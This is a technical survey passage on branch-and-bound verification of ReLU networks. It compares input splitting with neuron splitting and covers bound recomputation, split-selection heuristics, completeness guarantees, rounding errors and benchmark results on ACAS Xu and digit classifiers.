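A subproblem with U unstable ReLUs has up to 2^U combinations of ReLU states, so each neuron that becomes stable halves this maximum. If a cut stabilises three neurons in each half, the two halves together have at most 2 · 2^(U−3) combinations, a quarter of the original maximum. Stabilising one neuron in each half leaves the total unchanged, and stabilising none doubles it. This count is only a rough guide, because real searches visit far fewer combinations and a cut can also reduce the relaxation error of neurons that remain unstable. The number of stable neurons is still a useful signal, and the verifier Venus uses it to decide when to stop cutting the input box.

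The two-ReLU network f(x) = 1 + m + x1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) illustrates the formula. On the full box, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 both have ranges of width 2 + 2 = 4. Halving the interval of x1 reduces both widths to 3, and halving that of x2 as well reduces them to 2. At the centre of each quarter of the box, one neuron's value is then 1 or −1, which is half the width of its range from zero, so the range does not cross zero and the neuron is stable. The stable neuron is z1 where x1 and x2 have the same sign, and z2 where they have opposite signs.

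Smaller squares help only gradually. The neurons switch along the two diagonals of the box. In an N by N grid, with N even, the diagonals pass through 2N squares, each of which still has one unstable neuron. As N grows, the share of such squares falls, but their number rises. Cuts parallel to the axes cannot follow a diagonal exactly, so some verifiers cut the box along the neuron's own boundary instead.

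### Ranges in later layers

The effect carries forward because each layer's ranges determine those of the next. With interval arithmetic, a neuron in the next layer with weights W_k has a range of width

Σ |W_k| (ReLU(u_k) − ReLU(l_k)),

where l_k and u_k are the pre-activation limits of neuron k in the layer before. An inactive neuron adds nothing to this sum, an active one adds its full width times the weight, and an unstable one adds u_k times the weight. Narrowing an earlier range can never increase the sum.

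The same holds for the triangle relaxation. In *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices*, Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues (2019) bound every neuron with linear programs and point out that a smaller input box shrinks the feasible region of every program. The bounds in every layer therefore tighten or stay the same. Once all neurons are stable, the relaxation is exact.

A later neuron can even become stable before the neurons that feed it. Suppose a second layer contains a neuron with pre-activation v = 3/2 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2). On the full box its range includes both signs. Now restrict x1 to values between −1 and 0. Both z1 and z2 still run from −2 to 1, so both are unstable, with the upper line (z + 2)/3. But

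v ≥ 3/2 − (2x1 + 4)/3 = 1/6 − 2x1/3 ≥ 1/6,

so the second-layer neuron is always active. Interval arithmetic would miss this, because its lower limit for v is 3/2 − 1 − 1 = −1/2. The number of neurons that a verifier can treat as stable thus depends on its bounding method as well as on the box.

### Recomputing the ranges after a split

This helps only if the verifier recomputes the ranges. Bunel and colleagues measured the effect of recomputing them on a shallow network that predicts vehicle collisions and on a deeper ACAS Xu network. They centred a box on the point where the output is lowest and shrank it repeatedly. At each size, they computed one lower bound by changing only the input limits and keeping the triangles from the original box, and another by rebuilding the whole relaxation. Rebuilding gave tighter bounds on both networks, and the gap was larger on the deeper one.

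The two-ReLU network is an extreme case because the triangles from the full box give a lower bound on f of m − 1 for all values of x1 and x2. A verifier that kept those triangles would get the same bound on every smaller box, so no number of input splits would prove the property.

Recomputing the ranges is less straightforward after a neuron split. Bunel and colleagues' BaBSR replaces one of the split neuron's limits with zero and then updates the other ranges. This can tighten the ranges in later layers, but those in earlier layers do not depend on that limit. To tighten them, the verifier has to bound the earlier neurons again under the constraint the split adds.

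Another of their programs, reluBaB, does this by solving linear programs for every neuron after each split. It clearly outperformed Ehlers's verifier Planet on ACAS Xu, although both split neurons and use the same triangle relaxation. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the programs use different linear programming solvers. But reluBaB took 1.69 seconds on an average subproblem and Planet only 0.0015, so reluBaB's advantage must come from needing far fewer subproblems. On the convolutional digit classifier with 1,226 ReLUs, the extra computation took so long that reluBaB solved none of the easy properties within 100 seconds.

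Because of this cost, current verifiers usually compute the ranges of hidden neurons once and keep them during neuron splitting. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, where a new bounding pass through all layers can take 10 seconds per subproblem. Their method, Clip-and-Verify, stores the linear bounds from the first pass, which remain valid on any box inside the original one. Evaluating them again takes 0.3 seconds.

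What remains is to turn the neuron split into a smaller box. Suppose the split requires z ≤ 0 and the stored lower bound on z is g·x + h. Every input in this subproblem then satisfies g·x + h ≤ 0. If g_i is positive, this gives a new upper limit:

x_i ≤ (−h − Σ min(g_j x_j)) / g_i,

where the sum runs over all the other inputs and each minimum is over that input's range. If g_i is negative, the right-hand side is a lower limit instead. Zhou and colleagues call this step relaxed clipping.

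Clipping does not shrink the full input box of the two-ReLU network, because the neuron split's constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 0 gives only x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1, which the box already guarantees. After an input split that restricts x1 to between 0 and 1, the same constraint gives x2 ≤ 0. Then z2 = x1 − x2 ranges from 0 to 2, so the second neuron is stable and one neuron split has fixed the state of both neurons. Without this constraint, z2 would range from −1 to 2 and the second neuron would remain unstable.

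Clipping also makes input splitting more effective. It lets the verifier remove any part of the box where its linear lower bound on f already proves the property. For m = 0.6 and x1 between 0 and 1, the bound from the first input cut was m − 1/3 − x1/3, which is positive for x1 below 0.8, so only the strip from 0.8 to 1 is left to verify. In that strip, both pre-activations run from −0.2 to 2, so both neurons are almost stable, and the bound rises from −0.07 to 0.42. The other half works the same way, so the proof needs five bound computations instead of seven.

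Zhou and colleagues tested clipping with both input splitting and neuron splitting. With input splitting on ACAS Xu, clipping reduced the number of subproblems α,β-CROWN needed from 7.2 million to 3.1 million. Complete clipping, a more precise variant that bounds individual neurons directly under the constraints, reduced the number to 1.5 million. It took slightly longer overall (169 seconds against 151) because each subproblem required more computation. The gains for neuron splitting were smaller. On two benchmarks of 200 image problems each, complete clipping raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126 and from 135 to 140.

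### When many inputs feed the same neuron

The first-layer formula also shows why input splitting struggles with images, which have many inputs. Suppose x2 in the two-ReLU network is replaced by the average of k inputs, (y1 + … + yk)/k. If each y runs from −1 to 1, so does the average. Halving the range of y1 shortens the average's range only from 2 to 2 − 1/k, which is 1.99 for k = 100. With x1 between 0 and 1, this cut raises the lower bound from m − 0.6667 to m − 0.6656. It takes k such cuts in a row to confine the average to values between 0 and 1, and halving every y once produces 2^k boxes. The neuron-split proof still has four leaves, because z1 and z2 are still two linear functions of the inputs.

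Input splitting can still succeed here if the verifier splits x1, whose weight is still 1 in both neurons. Splitting x1 into four intervals of length 1/2 and leaving every y unsplit gives bounds of at least m − 0.4, which proves the property at m = 0.6 for any k. This no longer works if x1 is also an average of k inputs, because halving any one input then shortens the pre-activation ranges by only 1/k, from 4 to 4 − 1/k.

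Simple rules do not reliably pick x1. All k + 1 inputs have the same width, so a rule that cuts the longest side has to choose among them arbitrarily. Li and colleagues generally prefer a rule that uses the coefficients of the linear lower bound, but on the full box that bound is the constant m − 1, so every input scores zero.

### Choosing inputs with shadow prices

Rubies-Royo and colleagues choose the input whose split should most reduce the relaxation error of the ReLUs. They estimate this reduction using shadow prices, a term from economics for the rate at which the best achievable value changes as a constraint loosens. Here the constraints are the limits of the input box, and the values are the lower and upper limits l and u of each neuron's pre-activation.

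For the first layer, these rates are a by-product of solving the linear programs. In later layers, an input limit also acts indirectly, because it changes l and u for earlier neurons and so changes the lines of their triangles. The method therefore computes the rates layer by layer. It then estimates the new l and u of every neuron after a cut by multiplying each rate by the distance that the input limit moves. The score for cutting input i is

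L(i) = −Σ max(0, u) · min(0, l),

summed over all ReLUs with the estimated limits, and the verifier cuts the input with the lowest score. A neuron that should become stable adds zero. An unstable one adds −lu, which is twice the area of its triangle.

In the version with k = 100, the two neurons have a total of 8 before any split. Halving the range of x1 reduces the total to 4, while halving the range of one of the y inputs reduces it only to 7.96, so the method splits x1.

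ReluVal's gradient rule would also pick x1 here. The two rules pick different inputs when an input strongly affects the output without passing through an unstable neuron. If f also had the term 3(x3 + 1), with x3 between −1 and 1, the margin would still be m, but x3 would have the largest derivative, so the gradient rule would pick it. Splitting x3 would leave both ReLUs as unstable as before, and the bound for the half with x3 below zero would not change. ReluVal's monotonicity check would handle this simple case, but not one where the sign of the derivative is uncertain.

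Rubies-Royo and colleagues ran both rules in the same program on the ACAS Xu networks, with three hours per network. A time ratio below 1 means the shadow-price rule was faster.

| Property | Subproblems, gradient rule | Subproblems, shadow prices | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,241 | 4,541 | 0.87 |
| 2 (30 networks that both finished) | 799 | 553 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 464 | 164 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 84 | 82 | 0.92 |
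| 5 | 491 | 369 | 0.88 |
| 6 | over 1,808, timed out | 1,210 | below 0.68 |
| 8 | 95 | 245 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 947 | 737 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 105 | 63 | 0.77 |

Both rules timed out on property 7. Most of the time savings were modest, between 8% and 23%, with property 3 as the main exception. Properties 5 to 10 each involve only one network, so each of those results is weak evidence on its own.

Properties 2 and 8 are false on every network where the search finished, so their subproblem counts measure how soon the program found a violation. The program reports a violation only when it reaches a box where the relaxation is exact, and cuts that make neurons stable lead to such boxes sooner. Rubies-Royo and colleagues think this is why shadow prices did better than the gradient rule on property 2, timing out on two of 34 networks rather than four. On property 8, though, shadow prices needed more than twice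 as many subproblems as the gradient rule.

### Direct and indirect influence

In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) use an estimate that takes less computation and needs no linear programs. Their verifier, VeryDiff, compares two networks, such as a classifier and a smaller version made by removing neurons. One of its tasks is to prove that the two networks' outputs differ by less than a fixed tolerance everywhere in an input box. VeryDiff represents each neuron as a linear expression in the inputs plus error terms, with a new error term for each unstable ReLU.

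An input cut can tighten the output bounds in two ways. Its direct influence comes from the linear expression, which covers a smaller range when an input does. Its indirect influence comes from the unstable ReLUs, because some of them become stable and their error terms disappear. The coefficient e_i of input i in the output measures only the direct part. For the indirect part, VeryDiff stores a number d(j)_i for each error term j, which estimates how strongly input i affects the pre-activation of the ReLU that produced the term. The combined score is

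|e_i| + Σ |a_j| d(j)_i,

where a_j is the coefficient of error term j in the output. VeryDiff computes d(j) with the same formula, applied to that ReLU's pre-activation and the error terms from earlier layers. It adds up the scores over all outputs of both networks, multiplies by the width of the input and cuts the input with the highest result.

In the single network with k = 100, the linear terms in f cancel, so every input has a direct influence of zero, and direct influence alone cannot determine which input to split. Each ReLU has an error term with coefficient 1/2, which gives x1 an indirect influence of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 and each y an indirect influence of 0.01, so the score selects x1.

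Little experimental evidence supports this score. Teuber and colleagues say that it beat "more naive baselines" in preliminary experiments but give no figures. VeryDiff as a whole proved 150 equivalences between original and pruned ACAS Xu networks, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN. That difference cannot be attributed to the choice of splits, because the tools also compute bounds differently and α,β-CROWN ran on a single CPU thread, without the GPU it normally uses.

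## When each kind of splitting is guaranteed to finish

A verifier is complete for a class of problems if it always reaches the correct answer in finite time. For branch-and-bound to be complete, no branch may go on dividing forever, and the verifier must be able to settle any subproblem that it can no longer divide. Neuron splitting meets both requirements on ReLU networks if the bounding method takes the split constraints into account. Input splitting can go on forever when the margin is zero.

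### Neuron splits give a finite tree

A neuron split fixes the state of one ReLU in every node below it. In a network with N ReLUs, a branch therefore contains at most N splits, and the tree has at most 2^N leaves. This limit depends only on the network, not on the size of the box or the margin.

Once a branch has fixed every ReLU, f is a linear function of the inputs, and so is every pre-activation. The conditions z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 are then linear inequalities in the inputs, so a linear program can minimise f over the leaf. It has three possible outcomes:

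- No input satisfies all the conditions. The leaf is empty and the verifier discards it.
- The minimum is positive, which proves the property on this leaf.
- The minimum is zero or negative. The input that attains it is then a real counterexample, because the fixed states are the states the network really has at that input.

The Neurify paper by Wang and colleagues has a matching lemma that after splitting all n overestimated nodes into 2^n cases, the computed output has no error. Reluplex also depends on splits to guarantee that it finishes. As Bunel and colleagues explain, Reluplex repairs violated ReLU constraints one at a time, but a repair can break other constraints, so the process might never finish. Reluplex therefore splits any ReLU it has repaired too often.

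The argument applies only to piecewise-linear activation functions. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) claims completeness only for such functions, because a smooth activation is still curved on both sides of a split.

Most proofs stay far below the limit of 2^N. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, give an example with four ReLUs whose proof has five leaves, well under the limit of 16. But the guarantee is little help in predicting practical running times. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, tested their complete verifier on 100 robustness problems for a photograph classifier with 3,172 ReLUs. It used about 208,000 subproblems on average and still ran out of time on three problems after an hour. They note that real runs mostly finish or time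 out before the verifier has split every unstable neuron.

### Leaves need the split constraints

A bounding pass that ignores the split conditions still gives sound bounds, but it may leave a fully split case undecided. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, prove this with a very small network. It has one input x between −1 and 1 and two identical neurons, and its output is

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

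The output is always zero, so the property f ≥ 0 holds. Splitting both neurons gives four cases. The table shows the bound for each when the verifier minimises over the whole interval and ignores the conditions.

| First neuron | Second neuron | f in this case | Bound without the conditions | Inputs in this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x − x = 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 |
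| active | inactive | x | −1 | only x = 0 |
| inactive | active | −x | −1 | only x = 0 |

The last two cases have a bound of −1 and no neurons left to split, so the search is stuck. A linear program that includes the conditions finds that x must be zero, which gives the correct bound of 0. (Xu and colleagues define the inactive case as x < 0, which makes these two cases completely empty.)

Xu and colleagues then state that the search becomes complete if a linear program detects every empty leaf. That condition is too weak, because the split constraints can also matter in leaves that contain many inputs. For example, if the output is instead 0.1 + 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), its minimum is 0.1. A verifier that splits the neuron with weight 2 first proves neither half, so it splits the other neuron too. When both neurons are active, f = 0.1 + x. This leaf contains every x from 0 to 1, but the expression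 falls to −0.9 over the whole input interval. Removing empty leaves does not change that bound, so the verifier must minimise f subject to x ≥ 0, which gives 0.1.

Xu and colleagues' verifier avoids this gap because its linear programs compute new bounds as well as checking for empty cases. It runs them only when the fast bounds stop making progress, which in practice means once 12,000 unproven subproblems have accumulated. If a linear program settles a subproblem, the verifier tries the parent next, since settling the parent would remove all the subproblems below it.

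The problem does not appear in the two-ReLU network f(x) = 1 + m + x1 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). Both ReLUs have negative weights, so f is concave, and each of its four linear pieces lies on or above f over the whole box. Minimising a piece without its conditions therefore never gives a value below m.

β-CROWN, the method in the 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues, keeps the constraints without a linear programming solver. Suppose a split requires z ≥ 0, and the bounding pass has reached a linear lower bound a·x + c on f. For any β ≥ 0,

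f(x) ≥ a·x + c − βz

at every input in the subproblem, because the extra term is never positive there. Where z is negative, the term raises the expression, so inputs outside the subproblem pull the minimum down less. For a split with z ≤ 0, the sign of the extra term is reversed. In the example above, the bound 0.1 + x becomes 0.1 + x − βx, and β = 1 gives exactly 0.1.

The same device exposes empty cases. If one split requires x ≥ 0.5 and another requires x ≤ −0.5, then giving both conditions the same multiplier adds

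−β(x − 0.5) + β(x + 0.5) = β

to the bound. The bound grows without limit as β increases, and the verifier discards the subproblem as soon as it becomes positive.

Wang and colleagues prove that this makes neuron splitting complete. Once every neuron has a fixed state, the bound is a concave function of the multipliers, so gradient ascent with a suitable step size reaches its maximum. This maximum equals the linear program's optimum. Their experiments used only 20 steps per subproblem. Stopping early can loosen the bound, but the bound remains valid because every non-negative β is allowed.

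Keeping the constraints also speeds up searches that never reach a fully split leaf. Wang and colleagues imitated the older method by turning off the multipliers in their own code, then compared both versions on seven image classifiers with 200 images each. With the multipliers, the verifier proved robustness for a larger share of images on six networks, by 2.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and for the same share on the seventh. The rule for choosing neurons may also have differed, so the multipliers may not account for the whole gain.

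### Input splits reduce the error without removing it

The case for input splitting is that the overestimation error falls as the input intervals become narrower. In the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues draw this conclusion from ReluVal's argument that the network is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input.

The error in the bound on f depends on the bounding method, so continuity of the network alone doesn't guarantee that the error shrinks with the box. Let w be the longest side of a box. The range of a first-layer neuron is at most a constant times w, ReLU never widens a range, and each later layer multiplies the ranges by at most a constant that depends on its weights. The relaxation error of a neuron, −lu/(u − l), never exceeds a quarter of its range. The error in the bound on f is therefore at most Cw for some constant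 C.

If the margin m is positive, every box with w < m/C has a positive bound, so bisection finishes as long as its rule for choosing inputs keeps shrinking every side. This argument can't be used to predict how long bisection will take, because m is the quantity the verifier is trying to bound. It also doesn't apply when m is zero.

The two-ReLU network shows both limits. Its four linear pieces combine to f(x) = 1 + m − max(|x1|, |x2|), so f equals m along the whole edge of the input box. Consider a square of side w ≤ 1 in the corner at (1, 1), where both inputs run from 1 − w to 1. The first neuron is active, and z2 = x1 − x2 runs from −w to w, so its upper line is (z2 + w)/2. This gives

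f(x) ≥ 1 + m + x1 − (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + w)/2

= 1 + m − (x1 + x2)/2 − w/2

≥ m − w/2,

with the lowest value at the corner itself. The square needs no further division only if w < 2m.

The original box has sides of length 2, so k cuts of each input leave a corner square with w = 2^(1−k). The condition w < 2m becomes 2^(−k) < m, or k > log2(1/m). The corner therefore needs a depth of at most

2(⌊log2(1/m)⌋ + 1)

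for m up to 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. Sometimes one cut fewer is enough, because the rectangle between two square stages has an error of only w/3, where w is its longer side. The table gives the exact depth and number of leaves when the verifier always halves the longest side and halves x1 first in a square.

| Margin m | Depth at the corner | Leaves with input splits | Leaves with neuron splits |
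|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 28 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 14 | 72 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 108 | 4 |
| 0, for f ≥ 0 | no limit | never finishes | 4 |

At m = 0, the bound on the corner square is −w/2, which is negative for every w. Moving the cuts away from the midpoints does not help, because some box always contains the corner. If that box has sides w1 and w2, its bound is m − w1w2/(w1 + w2), which is also negative at m = 0. The four neuron-split leaves, however, all have a bound of exactly zero, which proves f ≥ 0.

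### The worst case in d dimensions

The number of leaves in the table grows slowly because only the four corners cause trouble. Elsewhere the boxes either have stable neurons or lie where f is comfortably above its minimum. In general, the error bound Cw guarantees much less. Suppose a problem has d inputs, each with a range of width W. Cutting every input k times leaves boxes of width W/2^k, and all of them have positive bounds once CW/2^k < m. The smallest such k gives at most

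(2CW/m)^d

leaves. With five inputs, halving the margin multiplies this limit by 32. In the two-ReLU network, C = 1/2 on squares, W = 2 and d = 2, so the limit is 4/m². For m = 0.01 that is 40,000, compared with the 72 leaves the search really needs.

Other networks do need many boxes. One example has three inputs between −1 and 1 and computes f(x) = m + ReLU(s) − ReLU(s), where s = x1 + x2 + x3, so its output is always m. If s runs from l < 0 to u > 0 on a box, the bound is m + lu/(u − l), which can be positive only if l or u is within 2m of zero. The plane s = 0 then cuts only a small corner off the box. Projected along the x3 axis, the part of the plane inside the box has an area of less than 2m², while the part inside the whole cube has an area of 3. Any proof by input splitting therefore needs more than 3/(2m²) boxes, however the cube is split. For m = 0.01, that is more than 15,000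 boxes. Neuron splitting needs at most four cases, provided that it keeps the constraints.

### False properties and δ-completeness

When the property is false, the verifier has to find an input that violates it. In each subproblem, Ferrari and colleagues test the corner of the box where the linear lower bound is smallest. That corner may not satisfy the conditions of earlier neuron splits, but it is still in the original box, so it is a real counterexample if it violates the property. Planet, by contrast, reports a counterexample only after it has assigned a state to every ReLU, according to Bunel and colleagues.

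With input splitting, finding a counterexample depends on how far f falls below zero. If the minimum m is negative and K is the Lipschitz constant, f is at or below zero at every input within |m|/K of the minimum point. The verifier never discards the box that contains this point, because a sound lower bound there is at most m. Once the box's sides are shorter than |m|/K, any test point inside it is a counterexample. This requires the search to eventually reach the box. If the search always finishes one half before starting the other, it could keep splitting a half whose minimum is exactly zero forever.

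The remaining difficulty arises when the minimum of f is zero. The property f > 0 is then false, but only inputs where f is exactly zero violate it, and the tests may miss them all. Charon, a verifier that combines gradient search with input splitting, avoids this with a weaker guarantee, which *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) calls δ-completeness. If Charon reports that a property holds, it does hold, but a reported counterexample only has to be within δ of a true one.

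Charon first uses gradient-based optimisation to look for an input x* with a low value of f. In its basic form, it reports x* if f(x*) ≤ 0. Otherwise it tries to prove the property on the region, and if that fails, it divides the region in two and repeats both steps on each part. A learned policy chooses the bounding method and where to cut. Smaller regions make the proof easier and make the optimiser more likely to find a violation if one exists.

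Replacing the test with f(x*) ≤ δ, where δ is the tolerance, guarantees that splitting finishes. If the test fails on a box of width w, then f(x*) > δ, so f is greater than δ − Kw throughout the box and the lower bound is greater than δ − (K + C)w. This is positive once w < δ/(K + C), so every box narrower than that yields either a proof or a reported input, whatever the margin is.

The drawback is that the answer is ambiguous for small positive margins. With δ = 0.01 and m = 0.005, the two-ReLU network satisfies f > 0, but the search may report the input (1, 1), where f is 0.005. The user can run the network on the reported input to check whether the violation is real. If it is not, the user still learns that the margin is at most δ.

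A verifier with a weaker guarantee can still solve more problems. Anderson and colleagues report that Charon solved 16.6 times as many of their benchmarks as Reluplex, which is complete in theory, and 2.6 times as many as ReluVal.

### Searches that mix both kinds of split

A verifier that uses both kinds of split keeps neuron splitting's guarantee of finishing only if every branch that remains open eventually receives all the neuron splits it still needs. A branch can contain at most N neuron splits, so a branch that never ends must contain infinitely many input splits. Input splits cannot increase the number of neuron splits a branch needs, because narrowing a box never makes a stable neuron unstable.

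The verifier is guaranteed to finish if it allows at most D input splits on any branch, which limits the tree to 2^(N+D) leaves. It is also guaranteed to finish if at least every tenth split is a neuron split, because no branch can then be longer than 10N. Always picking the split with the higher estimated gain does not guarantee this on its own, because the verifier might choose input splits forever.

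For the two-ReLU network at m = 0, two levels of input splits produce the four unit squares, each with one unstable neuron and a bound of −1/2. Splitting that neuron in every square gives eight leaves with bounds of zero. Neuron splitting alone needs half as many leaves, but bisection alone would never finish.

The verifier must also pass the neuron constraints on to every later subproblem, including those that input splits create. For example, if both neurons in the earlier network 0.1 + 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) are fixed as active and the interval is cut at zero, only one input in the lower half satisfies x ≥ 0. A verifier that drops this constraint computes a bound of −0.9 on that half, and further cuts always leave a piece next to x = −1 with a negative bound. Comparing each neuron's fixed state with its range on the smaller box would detect this conflict, but detecting conflicts that involve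 several neurons can require a linear program or multipliers. The finite limit also does not apply to a verifier that stores an enclosing box instead of the constrained set, as CORA does.

### Rounding errors

All these guarantees assume exact arithmetic, but real verifiers use floating-point numbers. Neurify works with 32-bit numbers and, like ReluVal, rounds every bound outwards. According to Wang and colleagues, a small loss of precision at one hidden neuron can grow considerably through later layers. Outward rounding protects soundness, but it adds an error that does not vanish when the boxes shrink or when every neuron has a fixed state. A property whose margin is smaller than this error can remain unproved. At m = 0, even the four-leaf proof could fail, because rounding may push a bound of zero slightly below zero.

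Floating-point precision also forces bisection to stop, but it can stop before the verifier has proved the property. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2^(−24) apart. After 25 cuts of each input, the corner square of the two-ReLU network is that narrow and the verifier cannot halve it again. Its bound is then m − 2^(−25), so the verifier cannot prove margins below about 0.00000003, even if all the other arithmetic is exact.

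Linear programming solvers introduce a different risk because they normally accept small violations of the constraints. A solver could declare a leaf empty when it contains an input, or return a minimum slightly above the true one. Either error could make the verifier report an invalid proof. Neurify rounds its own bounds safely but passes them to an off-the-shelf solver with its own floating-point arithmetic. β-CROWN is easier to protect. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so errors in the search for good multipliers don't invalidate it, and only the final evaluation of the bound needs safe rounding.

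False alarms, such as Reluplex's false counterexamples on ACAS Xu, are easier to catch. Running the network on the reported input exposes them unless f is so close to zero that rounding in the network's own computation determines its sign.

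## Choosing the kind of split before the search starts

A verifier that supports both input splits and neuron splits can choose one kind before the search begins and use it throughout. The usual rule is to split inputs if the network has few inputs and neurons if it has many inputs. This rule takes almost no computation, but it ignores the margin and the quality of the bounds.

### Why the number of inputs matters

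Worst-case counts give the rule some justification. Cutting each of d inputs k times produces 2^(dk) boxes, while splitting all U unstable neurons produces at most 2^U cases. Input splitting therefore has the smaller worst case as long as

k < U/d.

The ACAS Xu networks have 5 inputs and at most 300 unstable ReLUs, so this limit can be as high as 60 cuts per input, far more than any search could make. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 1,226 ReLUs, the limit is below 2, so cutting every pixel twice would produce more boxes than the network has combinations of neuron states.

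With W as the starting width of each input and Cw as the limit on the error for a box of width w, slightly more than log2(CW/m) cuts per input are enough to prove a property with margin m. Putting this into the first condition gives a rough criterion for input splitting:

d · log2(CW/m) < U.

The number of inputs is only one of the quantities in this criterion. The verifier can count the unstable neurons after one bounding pass, but m is unknown, and the verifier's estimate of C may be far too high. The two-ReLU network has only two inputs, so the usual rule selects input splits even at m = 0.01, where input splits need 72 leaves and neuron splits need 4.

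Both counts are also upper limits that real searches rarely approach, so the case for the rule rests mainly on experiments.

### Small networks: ACAS Xu and vehicle collisions

In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Lu and Kumar (2019) point out that a verifier can use either kind of split at any step. They add that ReLU splits are more effective on large networks, citing experiments by Bunel and colleagues that compared five branch-and-bound programs with several existing verifiers.

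| Program | What it splits | How it chooses | How it updates neuron ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaB | inputs | longest side of the box | linear programs |
| BaBSB | inputs | largest estimated bound after the split | linear programs |
| reluBaB | neurons | first unstable neuron in the earliest layer that has one | linear programs |
| BaBSR | neurons | largest estimated effect on the bound | fast approximate bounds |
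| BaBSRL | neurons | same as BaBSR | linear programs for one layer, fast bounds for the others |

BaB and reluBaB provide the cleanest comparison because they differ mainly in the kind of split. Both solve linear programs to update the neuron ranges after each split and use a simple rule to decide where to split.

The ACAS Xu test had 188 properties, with a limit of two hours for each. BaBSB, which splits inputs, solved 185 of them (98.40%) within one hour. Reluplex, which splits neurons, solved 149 (79.26%) within two hours, and BaBSB solved that many about a hundred times faster.

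Very little of this gap comes from the kind of split. BaB and reluBaB performed similarly, and Bunel and colleagues concluded that splitting neurons instead of inputs makes little difference on networks with few inputs. Choosing carefully which input to split mattered much more. On a subset of 20 properties, BaBSB needed about a tenth as many subproblems as BaB. Reluplex also had disadvantages unrelated to its splits. Its relaxation bounds the output of an unstable ReLU above by the constant u instead of the triangle's sloped line, and its linear programming solver was probably slower.

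The ACAS Xu test also lacked an important comparison between a careful choice of neuron and a careful choice of input. Bunel and colleagues left out BaBSR, which chooses neurons carefully, because its approximate neuron ranges are a poor choice for small networks, where tighter ranges are practical to compute.

The result was different on a second set of small problems, which contained 500 properties of a network that predicts vehicle collisions from six inputs, using hidden layers of 40 and 19 units. Most programs, including BaB, solved everything in about ten seconds, but reluBaB was much slower. This favours input splits, at least when the program fully updates the neuron ranges after each split. But Reluplex and Planet also split neurons, and they were among the fastest programs. Their bounds took less computation and were good enough for such a shallow network.

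### Digit classifiers with 784 inputs

The evidence for neuron splitting on problems with many inputs comes from the robust digit classifier with 1,226 ReLUs, on which Neurify did badly, and a larger one with 4,804. MIPplanet, the mixed-integer programming method in those tests, uses one binary variable for the state of each ReLU, so its solver also splits a neuron when it branches on one of these variables.

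On the easy properties of the smaller classifier, BaBSB solved far fewer than BaBSR or MIPplanet, but more than Reluplex, Planet, Neurify and reluBaB, which all split neurons and solved none. Neuron splitting was better than input splitting on this network only if the program also chose its neurons well and computed its bounds quickly.

One reason Bunel and colleagues give for input splitting doing worse than neuron splitting on large problems is the time needed to choose an input. BaBSB estimates a bound for both halves of every possible cut, which means 1,568 estimates for 784 inputs, while BaBSR scores all the unstable neurons in one backward pass.

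The second reason is that inputs make up only a small share of the possible splits in a large network. This is less convincing for the digit classifiers. The smaller one has 784 inputs and 1,226 ReLUs, so inputs are at least 39% of the options, and more if some neurons are stable. Even in the larger one, they are at least 14%. A better explanation is that splitting any single pixel has little effect.

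Bunel and colleagues then ran the strongest programs on 1,200 properties of the smaller classifier and 1,000 of the larger one, with a one-hour limit per property. On the smaller network, BaBSR clearly led MIPplanet on easy properties but fell slightly behind on the hardest. On the larger network, it led throughout. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's neuron scores become unreliable after many splits. Solving a linear program took 0.17 seconds on the smaller network and more than 5 seconds on the larger one, so BaBSR could make at most a tenth as many splits on the larger network. Its scores may therefore have remained useful until the time ran out.

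### Correlated neurons in small networks

TwinStream, a set of 81 artificial networks, provides the strongest evidence against a rule based only on the number of inputs. Bunel and colleagues used every combination of 5, 10 or 25 inputs; 2, 4 or 5 layers; 5, 10 or 25 hidden units; and a margin of 1, 10 or 100. They made neurons in the same layer highly correlated and made every property true.

On TwinStream, the two programs that split inputs, BaB and BaBSB, performed worst, and MIPplanet performed best. Across these three sets of problems with at most 25 inputs, BaB did better than reluBaB on vehicle collisions, the two differed little on ACAS Xu, and reluBaB did better on TwinStream.

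Correlation between neurons helps neuron splitting because fixing one neuron can narrow the ranges of the others. In the extreme case, two neurons' pre-activations are positive multiples of each other, so both neurons switch at the same inputs and one split determines both states. Input splitting still has to approximate the shared boundary with boxes, which is why the earlier function m + ReLU(s) − ReLU(s) needs so many boxes when m is small.

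Some of the TwinStream networks also have very few neurons. A network with 25 inputs and ten ReLUs has at most 1,024 combinations of neuron states, while halving every input once gives more than 33 million boxes. Comparing the number of inputs with the number of unstable neurons would lead a verifier to split neurons here, but a fixed limit on the number of inputs might not.

Correlation also made it harder to choose a neuron. BaBSR's score assumes that the rest of the network stays the same when one neuron is fixed, which is a poor approximation if several other neurons change with it. BaBSR and reluBaB were the weakest of the programs that split neurons. reluBaB's main problem was the time it spent solving linear programs. BaBSRL, which solves linear programs for only one layer after each split, did better than both.

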